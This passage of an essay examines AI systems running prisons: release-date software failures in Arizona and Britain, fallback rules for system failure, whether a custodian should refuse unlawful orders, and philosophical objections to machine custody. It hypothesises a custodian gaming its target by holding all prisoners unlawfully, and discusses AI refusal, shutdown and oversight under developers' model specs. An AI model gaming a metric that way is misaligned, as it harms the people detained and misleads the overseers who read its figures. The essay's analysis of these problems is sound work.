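The legislature's place in this ranking means little if nobody can update the software to apply a new law. In June 2019, Arizona's governor signed a law that let some people convicted of nonviolent offences leave prison sooner if they took part in programmes such as drug treatment. StateScoop's *Report: software glitch keeps Arizona inmates eligible for release behind bars* explains that they had earned one day off for every six served, and would now earn three days for every seven. On a five-year sentence, that means leaving after 42 months instead of about 51.

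The corrections department's software, ACIS, could neither identify the prisoners who qualified nor calculate their new release dates. Marginal Revolution's *The new version of "throwing away the key"* (2021) quotes a report by the Phoenix radio station KJZZ, in which a department source said, "We knew from day one this wasn't going to work." Whistleblower Network News' *Hundreds of Arizona inmates imprisoned past their release dates according to whistleblowers* reports that employees warned managers repeatedly and sent them a long report in October 2020, sixteen months after the governor signed the law.

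Inverse's *Arizona prisoners eligible for release are still behind bars* reports that the department admitted its staff were working out the dates by hand but denied holding anyone too long. It is hard to see how the department could have been sure, because if the software couldn't identify who qualified, managers had no reliable list of people to check. The whistleblowers' figure of hundreds is also an allegation, but they worked with the system.

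The legislature had corrected the prison's rules, but the correction didn't reach the prisoners. ACIS had no goals and didn't resist anybody, yet the effect on prisoners was the same as if a machine had refused to obey. A state that uses an AI custodian should treat it as broken from the day a new law takes effect until someone shows that it applies that law correctly. In the meantime, staff should decide the affected cases.

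### Release dates in England and Wales

In Britain's recent scandal, prisons and courts let people out too early. They mistakenly released 46 people in England and Wales in the year to March 2021 and 262 in the year to March 2025, according to the House of Commons Library's *Prisoners released in error*. The release rules had become much more complicated. Until 2020, almost everyone serving a fixed-length sentence left halfway through it, according to the Institute for Government. By November 2025, staff had more than 500 pages of guidance to follow, as the Ministry of Justice acknowledged in *Deputy Prime Minister announces new measures to bear down on releases in error*.

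That announcement promised up to £10 million for AI and other technology after Chelmsford prison freed Hadush Kebatu, a sex offender it should have handed over for deportation. A calculator would not have prevented this mistake. Owens thinks reception staff probably didn't know that the code "DEIRC" on their list meant a move to an immigration removal centre, and assumed he was going free.

A specialist team at Wandsworth prison looked for "quick fixes", possibly including AI that would calculate sentences (Prisoners' Advice Service, *HMP Wandsworth to trial AI to stop early release errors*, 2025). The AI tools that Owens describes do more modest jobs, and none of them decides who is released. One sends court warrants to the right prison, and in its first full week of testing at Wandsworth it found 15 misdirected warrants a day. Another spots prisoners who appear in the records under several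 names. A chatbot for staff answers questions about sentencing policy.

The Calculate Release Dates Service, which the prison service introduced in 2024, comes closer, because it works out the dates themselves. Officials told Owens that it was 99.996 per cent accurate, or wrong about once in 25,000 calculations. But they based this figure on reported bugs, so a mistake that nobody noticed counted as a success. By that measure, OxRec would have looked perfect for seven years. Owens had seen no persuasive evidence that the service was reducing errors, since it can only be as accurate as the data staff type in. Staff were still doing paper calculations alongside it.

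Recorded mistaken releases fell by 32 per cent to 179 in the year to March 2026. The Ministry of Justice only began deploying the new AI tools across its prisons around the end of that year, so they can't explain most of the fall. The previous year's total of 262 also included a batch of releases that resulted from a single legal oversight in an early release scheme.

The prison system in England and Wales soon faced a test much like Arizona's. A new law would let eligible prisoners leave after a third of their sentence instead of 40 or 50 per cent. Late in the summer of 2026, the government postponed the change by a month and restricted who qualified, as Neilson explains in *Early release and the progression model*. The authorities then updated more than 20 digital systems in September, according to the UK government's *Prisons and probation*. The rules took effect on 1 October, and about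 700 people left that day, according to British media cited in Xinhua's *Early release of prisoners begins in England, Wales under new scheme* (2026). Unlike Arizona, England and Wales updated their systems before the new rules took effect, but the government has given no error rate for the new release dates.

Nobody outside the prison service can tell how many people it holds too long because, as Owens points out, it doesn't publish figures on unlawful detention. In the Ministry of Justice's *Calculate release dates* (2022), staff described finding another prison's mistake after a transfer and having to release someone at once because the correct date had already passed. Owens warns that efforts to prevent mistaken releases could increase unlawful detention.

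Suppose 100 prisoners are due out today and each has an unresolved query on file, but only three are wanted on another warrant. Holding all 100 for two days would prevent three mistaken releases. It would also keep 97 people in prison unlawfully, for 194 days in total, but the published figures would show only the drop in mistaken releases. A custodian whose target was to reduce mistaken releases would hold all 100.

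### When the system stops working

In the off-switch game, switching the robot off is harmless, but Soares and colleagues acknowledge that defining a safe shutdown is itself a difficult problem. In prisons, for example, some electric locks open when the power fails and others stay shut, and neither kind suits every emergency.

In 2012 a fire at Comayagua prison in Honduras killed more than 350 people, many of them behind locked doors. Their deaths are a strong argument for locks that open in an emergency. But if a man has a heart attack alone in his cell, a nurse needs to get in and the rest of the wing can stay locked. If members of rival gangs live on the same landing, opening every door could get someone killed.

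When an AI custodian fails, control should therefore pass to staff on site. They need keys that work without the software and a route from every cell to a secure yard in case of fire. The call button in each cell should ring an officer directly, and any power to immobilise people remotely should end the moment the system fails. All this requires enough officers on every shift who know how to run the prison by hand, so a prison that has cut its staff in reliance on the software will be unable to switch it off when it fails.

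Decisions need fallback rules as well as doors. Keeping everyone where they are sounds cautious, but it is lawful only until somebody's time is up. More specific rules would be better:

- If the law fixes a prisoner's release date, that date stands and staff carry out the release.
- If release is a matter of judgement, the case goes to a human board with a deadline.
- Security levels stay as they were, and staff may lower them.
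- Isolation ends when the authorised period does, unless an officer with the power to renew it has seen the prisoner.

These rules would sometimes free a dangerous person whom a working system would have held. A board that could meet the same day would reduce that risk, but its members would have to be on call.

### The obedient jailer

If a government cancelled elections, it could order an AI custodian that worked perfectly and always obeyed the authorities to detain the opposition. Locking up thousands of people has always required the cooperation of many officers. If 1,000 officers receive an unlawful order and each has a 5 per cent chance of refusing, about 50 will refuse and some of them will probably talk to a journalist, but 1,000 copies of one model will very likely all respond the same way.

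A custodian that judged every order for itself would be dangerous in a different way. It might refuse to serve a dictator, but it might also refuse to apply a harsh law passed by an elected parliament, or to free someone whom a court had ordered released. If it ran every prison in the country and misunderstood the law, it could disobey lawful orders in all of them at once.

An AI custodian could refuse an order without resisting the people who give it. It could decline to lock someone up, tell the officials so openly, and leave them free to do the job themselves or switch the custodian off. It would not unlock the doors or lie to the governor. It could refuse to add to anyone's hardship when the order to do so lacked legal authority, but it could never refuse a genuine court order to release someone or an authorised order to stop.

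Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, gives a very high priority to not undermining human oversight, but it rejects blind obedience. Claude may refuse to take part in something it considers wrong, but may not use deception, sabotage or escape to prevent it. The constitution also argues that illegitimate seizures of power have needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, so Claude should refuse to help with one, even if the request comes from Anthropic.

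The December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec relies more on a chain of command. OpenAI's rules come first, then the instructions of the business that deploys the model, then those of the user. The model must not pursue goals of its own, such as avoiding shutdown. It must not break the law or appoint itself an enforcer of law or morality. Under these rules, a custodian should decline to carry out a plainly illegal detention, but it shouldn't report the governor to the police on its own initiative.

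Neither company wrote its document for prisons, and neither document gives courts a place in the ranking. Both tell the model to treat instructions in the documents it reads as information, not commands. A judge's release order would normally reach the model as one of those documents, while the prison, as the customer, could give it direct instructions. Anthropic also gives its own official processes the final say on safety. A state would have to write the court's authority into the custodian's instructions and make sure the prison couldn't edit them.

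These documents set out how the developers intend their models to behave, but the models do not always behave that way. Anthropic's document covers only its general-access models, so a version built for a prison service might follow different rules.

An AI custodian that objects to an unlawful order should refuse to admit anyone new, but it should keep feeding the people already in its cells and letting in doctors and lawyers. If it stopped working entirely, those people would go without meals. A government set on unlawful detention could still replace it with a model that never refuses. Unlawful detention would be harder if the law required a human officer to carry out every admission, because the government would then need the officers' cooperation too.

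## Whether a person may rightfully be held by a machine

Suppose engineers and legislators solved every problem discussed so far. A state has an AI custodian that predicts reoffending better than any parole board and accepts correction from those entitled to give it. Prisoners can appeal its decisions to a judge, and it is as lenient as a good board. It refuses parole to Daniel, who has served six years of a ten-year sentence for robbery. A good board would have refused him too.

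If Daniel still has a complaint, it must be that a machine had no right to hold him, however well it did the job.

### The ruling against private prisons

No court seems to have ruled on that complaint, but Israel's Supreme Court has ruled on a similar one about companies. In 2004 Israel's parliament authorised the country's first private prison, for up to 800 people, near Beersheba. A law school's human rights division, a retired senior prison officer and a prisoner challenged the law. In *Academic Center of Law and Business v. Minister of Finance* (2009), the court struck it down by eight votes to one.

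The challengers warned that a company would treat prisoners worse than the state did. The court thought this a reasonable fear but did not rely on it, because the evidence from other countries was mixed and the prison had never opened. The court's president, Dorit Beinisch, argued instead that the transfer was wrong in itself:

1. A state may take away someone's liberty only to serve an essential public interest.
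2. The legitimacy of holding him therefore depends on whether his jailer acts mainly for the public or for itself.
3. A company runs a prison first and foremost to make money.
4. Giving a company the prison therefore violates the prisoners' rights, even if it treats them exactly as the state would.

Beinisch argued that the people who run a prison take away the prisoner's liberty every day they keep him there, even though their power to do so comes from the court's sentence. She was right, so a company that runs a prison does more than carry out the court's order. This matters for Daniel because a valid sentence from a human judge does not settle who may carry it out.

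The third premise is weaker. Volokh (2026), in *What's (Fundamentally) Wrong with Privatization?*, argues that the court compared an ideal of public service with a stereotype of business. Some public officers care only about their pay, and a contractor's managers may be former prison officials who want to do the job well. Justice Levy, who dissented, thought that the state had exchanged its powers for powers of supervision and that the court should wait to see how the prison turned out.

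This argument would not apply to a machine owned by the state, which would have no shareholders or private interest. But a state might well rent its AI custodian. If it paid the developer a daily fee for each prisoner, the developer would earn more the longer people stayed, and could affect the length of their stay through its updates. The state could avoid this by paying a flat fee and controlling the updates. Volokh recommends imagining a clever defender of privatisation who rewrites the contract whenever a critic finds a bad incentive. If a new contract can answer an objection, it is not an objection in principle.

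The ruling also contains an argument that doesn't depend on profit. Beinisch wrote that using force to imprison people is democratically legitimate only if the state's own organs do it. *Constitutional limits to privatization* (2010) suggests that the decision would have been more legitimate if the court had relied on a ban on privatising core government powers instead of on prisoners' rights. Neither version explains why a machine authorised by parliament could not be one of the state's organs. Beinisch quotes Thomas Hobbes, who wrote in *Leviathan* (1651) that when the sovereign authorises ministers to imprison criminals, whatever they do by that authority "is the act of the Common-wealth". But parliament had authorised the Israeli company too. If authorisation is enough, both the company and a machine authorised in the same way should pass Hobbes's test.

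### Acts that only officials can perform

The legal philosophers Avihay Dorfman and Alon Harel have tried to explain why authorisation isn't enough. Dorfman and Harel (2012), in *The Case Against Privatization*, argue that a private jailer can do exactly what the state orders without the result being the state's act. A stranger in the public gallery who shouts "guilty" at the right moment hasn't convicted anyone. The stranger has no authority at all, of course, whereas a contractor has some, so they need a fuller argument. Volokh's account of their later book and their own work on AI suggest the following one:

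1. Punishment condemns a crime on behalf of the political community, and only the community can condemn it in that way.
2. A jailer acts for the community only by deferring to its point of view instead of following his own.
3. Running a prison takes too much judgement for written orders to guarantee this. The jailer must belong to a group of officials who work out together what the public interest requires, and politicians must be able to guide and change what the group does.
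4. An AI system can't meet these conditions.
5. When an AI system holds Daniel, the community is therefore not punishing him.

Dorfman and Harel (2024), in *Why Not Artificial Intelligence?*, defend something close to the fourth premise. They argue that decisions made in the public's name must be transparent and open to participation and challenge. AI decisions often fail these tests, and Dorfman and Harel think the failure is structural rather than a passing fault of current technology. *The Impoverished Publicness of Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) similarly warns that its concerns are likely to persist even if engineers overcome bias and opacity.

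A machine can do surprisingly well on the second premise, however. If parliament enacted a points table, its decisions would be more deferential than any officer's, because the table would leave no room for a jailer's own opinions. A language model does exercise judgement, but a minister could change its instructions for every prison in an afternoon, which no minister has managed with thousands of officers. Daniel can also challenge his custodian by appealing to a judge.

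Discussion among officials would be missing. Members of a parole board argue about cases like Daniel's and learn from them, and some of what they learn reaches the ministers and legislators who write the rules. After ten years of machine decisions, perhaps nobody in government would have thought hard about why men like Daniel are still in prison. That would be a loss, though a state could recover some of it by having officials and citizens debate a sample of cases in public every year and change the custodian's instructions when they disagreed with its decisions.

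The third premise may also demand too much. Volokh points out that politicians can't direct a jury, and most people would be alarmed if they tried, yet a jury's verdict seems as public as any decision could be. If a jury can speak for the community without political guidance, a custodian may not need it either.

Because the argument depends on condemnation, it also has an odd gap. It would bar a machine from holding convicted robbers but not people awaiting trial, migrants in detention or patients in compulsory psychiatric care, none of whom are being condemned for anything. Dorfman and Harel could reply that other kinds of detention are also inherently public, but they would have to show this separately for each.

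*Consequences Matter More* suggests, more radically, that even if only officials can punish, a state could decide it does better with something that looks the same but isn't punishment, which the article calls "schpunishment". Daniel might not notice the difference. But a state that held him without condemning him would have to justify his confinement by its benefits, such as public safety, and could no longer hold him for another year just because he deserved it.

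### Judges who could stand trial

A juror who convicts a neighbour of theft knows that another jury could one day convict her. The machine that refused Daniel will never apply for parole. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, think that this matters even if the machine decides better than people do. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

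1. In a democracy, people should be judged by those with whom they share the burdens of self-government.
2. Sharing those burdens means being vulnerable to the same kind of judgement.
3. A machine can't be put on trial or sent to prison.
4. A machine should therefore not judge people.

Some writers conclude that the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants. This is partly a joke, but it shows how demanding their argument is, because a robot defendant would have to be able to lose something by going to prison. If the aim is to make prisons more humane, it would be strange to build a machine that can suffer so that it may send people to prison.

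On one reading, the second premise requires judges to feel that they could have been in the defendant's place, and many human judges don't meet that requirement. A judge who jails a homeless man for stealing food will almost certainly never be in his position, and an adult who sentences a 15-year-old will never be tried as a child. Some judges are sympathetic enough to imagine being in the defendant's place anyway, but they then meet the requirement through imagination, not through any real risk of ending up there.

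The premise is much more convincing if it means that nobody should rule others while being exempt from the law. But the people who ought to satisfy it are those who govern through the machine. The legislators who authorised it and the minister who writes its instructions could end up in its custody. They would be less likely to accept cruel instructions if they could not get a human board for themselves or their children.

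Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies more generally that role reversal is a formal ideal that serves substantive ends, and that AI judges might achieve those ends without it. One such end is presumably to stop judges from favouring their own class. A human judge who was above the law might well do so, but a machine has no class to favour, though it can pick up people's prejudices from its training data.

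Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023), in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, have since argued that role reversal makes mercy easier and that mercy cannot be automated, even in principle. Whether this is true depends on what mercy is, and Daniel's custodian is by assumption as lenient as a good board. If the custodian still lacks something, a state could supply it by letting a panel of citizens chosen by lot release anyone the machine holds.

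### Who answers for a wrongful detention

Suppose the custodian makes a mistake and keeps Daniel in prison for 60 days after his sentence ends. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap" in such cases. When a machine learns its behaviour from data, its makers and operators can't fully predict what it will do, so it seems unfair to blame them. Blaming the machine achieves nothing. If somebody must answer for every wrongful detention, and nobody can answer for this one, it seems the state should never have given the machine the power to detain people.

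But Daniel could want three different things from whoever answers for his detention, and the gap affects some more than others. Compensation is the easiest to provide. Michelle Evans left Brockhill prison in England 59 days late in 1996. The governor had calculated her release date as the courts then required, but in her case the judges decided that their earlier rulings were wrong. In 2000 the House of Lords upheld an award of £5,000 for false imprisonment, although the governor had done nothing blameworthy. A state could accept the same liability for its AI custodian, and Daniel wouldn't have to prove that anyone had been careless.

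A prisoner who wants to get out can file a habeas corpus petition, which asks a court to make the jailer justify the detention. If the jailer can't, the court orders the prisoner's release. Under American federal law, the order to justify the detention goes to the person who has custody of the prisoner, and the US Supreme Court said in 1885 that this means someone with the power to bring the prisoner before the court.

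A prisoner whose petition names the wrong jailer can lose years. The US military held José Padilla, an American citizen, as an enemy combatant in a naval prison in South Carolina. In 2002 his lawyer petitioned a court in New York and named the defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, as the jailer. Two years later the Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that the petition should have named the prison's commander and been filed in South Carolina, so Padilla's lawyers had to start again.

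Daniel would gain nothing by naming the AI system, because a judge can't jail software for ignoring an order, as they could a warden. He should name the prison's governor, who can bring him to court as long as the prison has manual keys. If only the developer could open the doors, the developer would arguably have custody of him, possibly from another continent. An English case suggests how courts might handle this. In 1923 the British government sent Art O'Brien to Dublin, where the new Irish state interned him. The Court of Appeal still ordered the Home Secretary in London to bring him to court, because it was unclear whether the Home Secretary had given up control of him, and O'Brien was brought back.

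A state with an AI custodian should therefore name a human officer as each prisoner's legal jailer and give that officer the means to release him. The officer would also have to tell the court why the prisoner is being held. For a convicted prisoner like Daniel, that is fairly easy, because the officer can produce the sentence and a judge can see whether it has ended. But if a machine had ordered the detention of someone awaiting trial, its decision would be the only ground for holding him, and the officer could report that decision but not defend it. This is a good reason to require a human judge to order any detention that no court has already authorised.

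Third, Daniel might want there to be someone who deserves the blame. John Danaher (2016) called the lack of a suitable culprit a "retribution gap", and compensation can't fill it. There is also a danger that a state will blame the wrong person. Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for how people who had little control over an automated system absorb the blame when it fails. The officer whose name is on Daniel's file would be an obvious person to blame.

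Human custodians often escape blame too. American judges can't be sued for damages over their judicial decisions, even malicious ones. In 2012 Darren Rainey, a prisoner with schizophrenia, died after officers in Florida locked him in a hot shower for nearly two hours, and prosecutors charged no one. But everyone knew which officers to investigate. With an AI custodian, investigators might find only a series of reasonable decisions by people who had never heard of Daniel. The responsibility objection therefore remains valid as a point about blame, but that seems too weak to outweigh a large reduction in wrongful detention.

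### Being heard by a person

Daniel might say that he wanted to explain himself to someone. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron (2011) explained why this matters. Deciding what to do with a person, he wrote, is different from deciding what to do about a rabid animal or a dilapidated house, because a person has a point of view, and a legal hearing respects his dignity by paying attention to it. The Nation (2026) objects that robot judges are "not deliberating; they're just computing", and can't reproduce the feeling of having your argument heard. Together, these points make an argument: the state owes Daniel a hearing, only a being that can understand his point of view can give him one, and a machine can't understand it.

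Feeling heard is a poor guide to whether someone has had a hearing. In an experiment by Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley (1990), students thought a procedure fairer if they could give their opinion, even when they gave it after the experimenter had announced the decision. A prison could exploit this by building a sympathetic machine that listened to Daniel for hours and then ignored everything he said, and he might leave satisfied without having had a hearing.

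In a study by Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia (2022), Americans rated human judges as fairer than AI judges across several kinds of case, including bail and sentencing. But a hearing and understandable reasons both made the AI proceedings seem fairer, and an AI judge that offered them could seem about as fair as a human judge who offered neither. Many real prisoners get a human who offers little, such as a parole board member who decides from the papers alone or a bail judge on the telephone.

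Whether a machine understands Daniel is a harder question, and nobody knows how to settle it. The law could at least require that what he says can change the result and that the reasons he is given answer his arguments. A custodian of the kind imagined here would meet both requirements. That may not be enough, because a man who learns that he will spend four more years in a cell may want another person to look him in the eye and tell him why. It seems callous to dismiss this wish as a mistake about how decisions work. But it supports a right to see a human being rather than a ban on machine decisions, because some prisoners would rather have the better odds or the faster answer.

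### Whether better decisions give a right to decide

Joseph Raz's theory of authority, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), seems to support custody by machines. He argued that a person normally has authority over others if they would act more successfully on the reasons they already have by following that person's directives than by using their own judgement. A patient, for example, has reason to get well and is more likely to do so by taking the dose a doctor orders. Raz added that this doesn't hold where deciding for oneself matters more than deciding correctly.

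Applied to custody, his theory gives the following argument:

1. Officials have strong reasons to free harmless people and to hold only those whose confinement is justified.
2. They would do this more reliably by following the AI custodian than by using their own judgement.
3. In custody, deciding correctly matters more than officials deciding for themselves.
4. Officials should therefore treat the custodian's decisions as binding.

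This gives the machine authority over the parole board, which isn't quite the same as authority over Daniel. He isn't following a directive when he stays behind a locked door. Stephen Darwall also objected to Raz that expertise alone doesn't give anyone the standing to demand obedience. A retired detective might be better than any court at identifying burglars, but that doesn't entitle her to lock them up. The custodian needs legal authority as well as accuracy, so Raz's argument can't replace an argument about who may act for the public.

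The third premise is convincing if it concerns only officials. A board member's wish to decide for herself counts for very little against a harmless man's freedom. But a community may also have an interest in deciding for itself whom it punishes, which is why Dorfman and Harel's worry still applies. The answer probably depends on how much the community still decides. It has delegated a task if it writes the custodian's instructions, debates its cases and can take back the power, but it has given up part of its self-government if it has forgotten how to do any of these things.

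Mirko Bagaric, one of the scholars who proposed home detention with remote electric shocks, has defended algorithmic decisions more broadly. In *Erasing the Bias Against Using Artificial Intelligence to Predict Future Criminality* (2020), Bagaric, Dan Hunter and Nigel Stobbs argue that critics misunderstand algorithms. They say that an algorithm's quality depends on how people design it, and that its lack of feelings makes it more objective and predictable than human decision-makers. They write in the subtitle that algorithms are "color blind and never tire".

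The claim about design helps to answer the public authority objection, because a formula that elected representatives have approved carries out human decisions. But its defenders then have to accept that people are also responsible for its mistakes, so they can't blame the computer for a wrongful detention. The claim about race is much weaker, because a program that never sees race can still rely on skewed arrest records, and its designers still face the central choice in the COMPAS dispute.

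It is also unclear what counts as a "better" decision about how much punishment someone deserves. *Punishment and Artificial Intelligence* describes a hypothetical algorithm that seems very good at sentencing and raises the question of how to compare it with human judges. Researchers can check whether a released prisoner reoffended, but nothing that happens later can show that ten years was the right sentence for Daniel's robbery. Raz's argument is therefore more persuasive for release decisions based on risk than for sentencing.

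### The prisons people run now

The four objections compare the machine with a human custodian who represents the public, listens and answers for mistakes. Real custodians are often much worse than this. In a US government survey from 2011 and 2012, about 2.4 per cent of state and federal prisoners reported sexual misconduct by staff within the previous year. In 2022 a jury convicted the former warden of a women's federal prison in Dublin, California, of sexually abusing prisoners in his custody. He was fully a public official in Dorfman and Harel's sense.

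Neglect and delay harm many more people. A federal judge found in 2005 that bad medical care in California's prisons was needlessly killing a prisoner every six or seven days. The US Justice Department found that more than a quarter of the people Louisiana released between January and April 2022 had been held past their release dates. Someone held three months too long because prison staff forgot to release him gains little from having human custodians.

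How much an AI custodian would help depends on the kind of abuse. It could release people on time if its data were correct, and it could reduce overcrowding by finding more people who were safe to release. Overcrowding was a main cause of California's medical failures. An AI custodian would do much less about assaults by staff, because somebody still has to search prisoners and take them to hospital. To remove that danger, a state would have to replace most of its officers, and it would then risk leaving prisoners in isolation. The comparison with real prisons therefore supports machine control over release dates far more than machine control over everything.

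Critics can fairly add that a state could fix these problems without AI, by hiring nurses, prosecuting abusers and checking release dates. But a prisoner serving his sentence now is entitled to ask how long he should wait. Critics can properly insist, though, that real software be compared with real prisons and parole boards, because a perfect version of either will always look better than a real version of the other.

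### Three ways to give a machine less power

The objections apply more strongly to some custodial powers than to others, so a state might look for an arrangement that avoids most of the objections. The table shows how well three possible arrangements do this.

| Objection | AI may only release | Prisoner chooses AI | AI sets minor conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public authority | Mostly avoided | Remains | Mostly avoided |
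| Reciprocity | Mostly avoided | Partly avoided | Mostly avoided |
| Responsibility | Avoided for prisoners, remains for victims | Remains | Mostly avoided |
| Being heard | Avoided for those released | Avoided if the choice is free | Partly avoided |

Letting a machine free people but never detain them is attractive because a state needs a much stronger justification for holding someone than for letting him go. Nobody would be in prison by the machine's order, and a prisoner it freed would be unlikely to complain that he had not been heard.

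The people the machine doesn't release may have more to complain about. Suppose 1,000 prisoners apply for parole and 200 would reoffend. The machine releases 400, of whom 20 reoffend. Of the 600 who remain, 180 would reoffend, so the average risk in this group is 30 per cent, up from 20 per cent among all the applicants. A board that knows this will treat each of them as more dangerous, although the machine has made no decision against anyone. A state could have the board decide first and let the machine review only its refusals. But then board members might refuse people more readily, trusting the machine to free anyone who was safe.

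The 20 who reoffend would also have victims, whose families would ask who had released these people. A parole board can at least explain its decision to them. Many parole systems also let victims describe their fears before a release, but if a machine freed someone overnight, a woman could meet her attacker in the street without warning. A release-only system should therefore notify victims, allow time to set conditions such as a ban on contact, and exclude crimes where a single mistake would do the most harm. The state should also compensate anyone injured by a prisoner whom a machine released, since it chose to take that risk for them.

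Letting Daniel choose between a board and a machine would answer his complaint about not being heard by a person. Such a choice has a precedent in American courts, where defendants can often give up a jury and have a judge decide their case, though in federal cases the prosecution and the judge must agree.

A prisoner's consent can't give a machine the right to act for the public, however, and his choice may not be free. If the board takes nine months to hear a case and the machine takes a day, most people will choose the machine. Prisoners will also choose whichever is more likely to free them. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 applicants are harmless and 200 would reoffend, and that a board and a machine each classify 70 per cent of each group correctly but make unrelated mistakes. Either one alone would free 560 harmless people and 60 who would reoffend. If every prisoner could tell which would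 free him and chose accordingly, 728 harmless people and 102 who would reoffend would be freed. Real prisoners couldn't predict the decisions this well, though their lawyers would try to. The state could limit the problem by making prisoners choose before either decision-maker had published its record, but their choice would then be less informed.

**Minor conditions.** A machine might instead decide small matters, such as the time of a visit or who gets the last place in a cookery class. A bad decision would be easy to reverse, and few people think that officials must make such decisions on the community's behalf.

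It is hard to know which matters are minor. In March 2000 Robert Stewart, a prisoner with a history of violence and racism, attacked his cellmate, Zahid Mubarek, at Feltham young offender institution in London. Mubarek, who was 19, was due to go home that morning and died a week later. Officers had treated the choice of cell as routine. Small decisions also add up, since missed courses can count against a man at parole. A condition should count as minor only if staff can reverse it within a day, it can't put a prisoner or anyone else in danger, and it doesn't affect when the prisoner is released. Under that rule, a machine could choose the time of Daniel's visit, but an officer would have to choose his cellmate.
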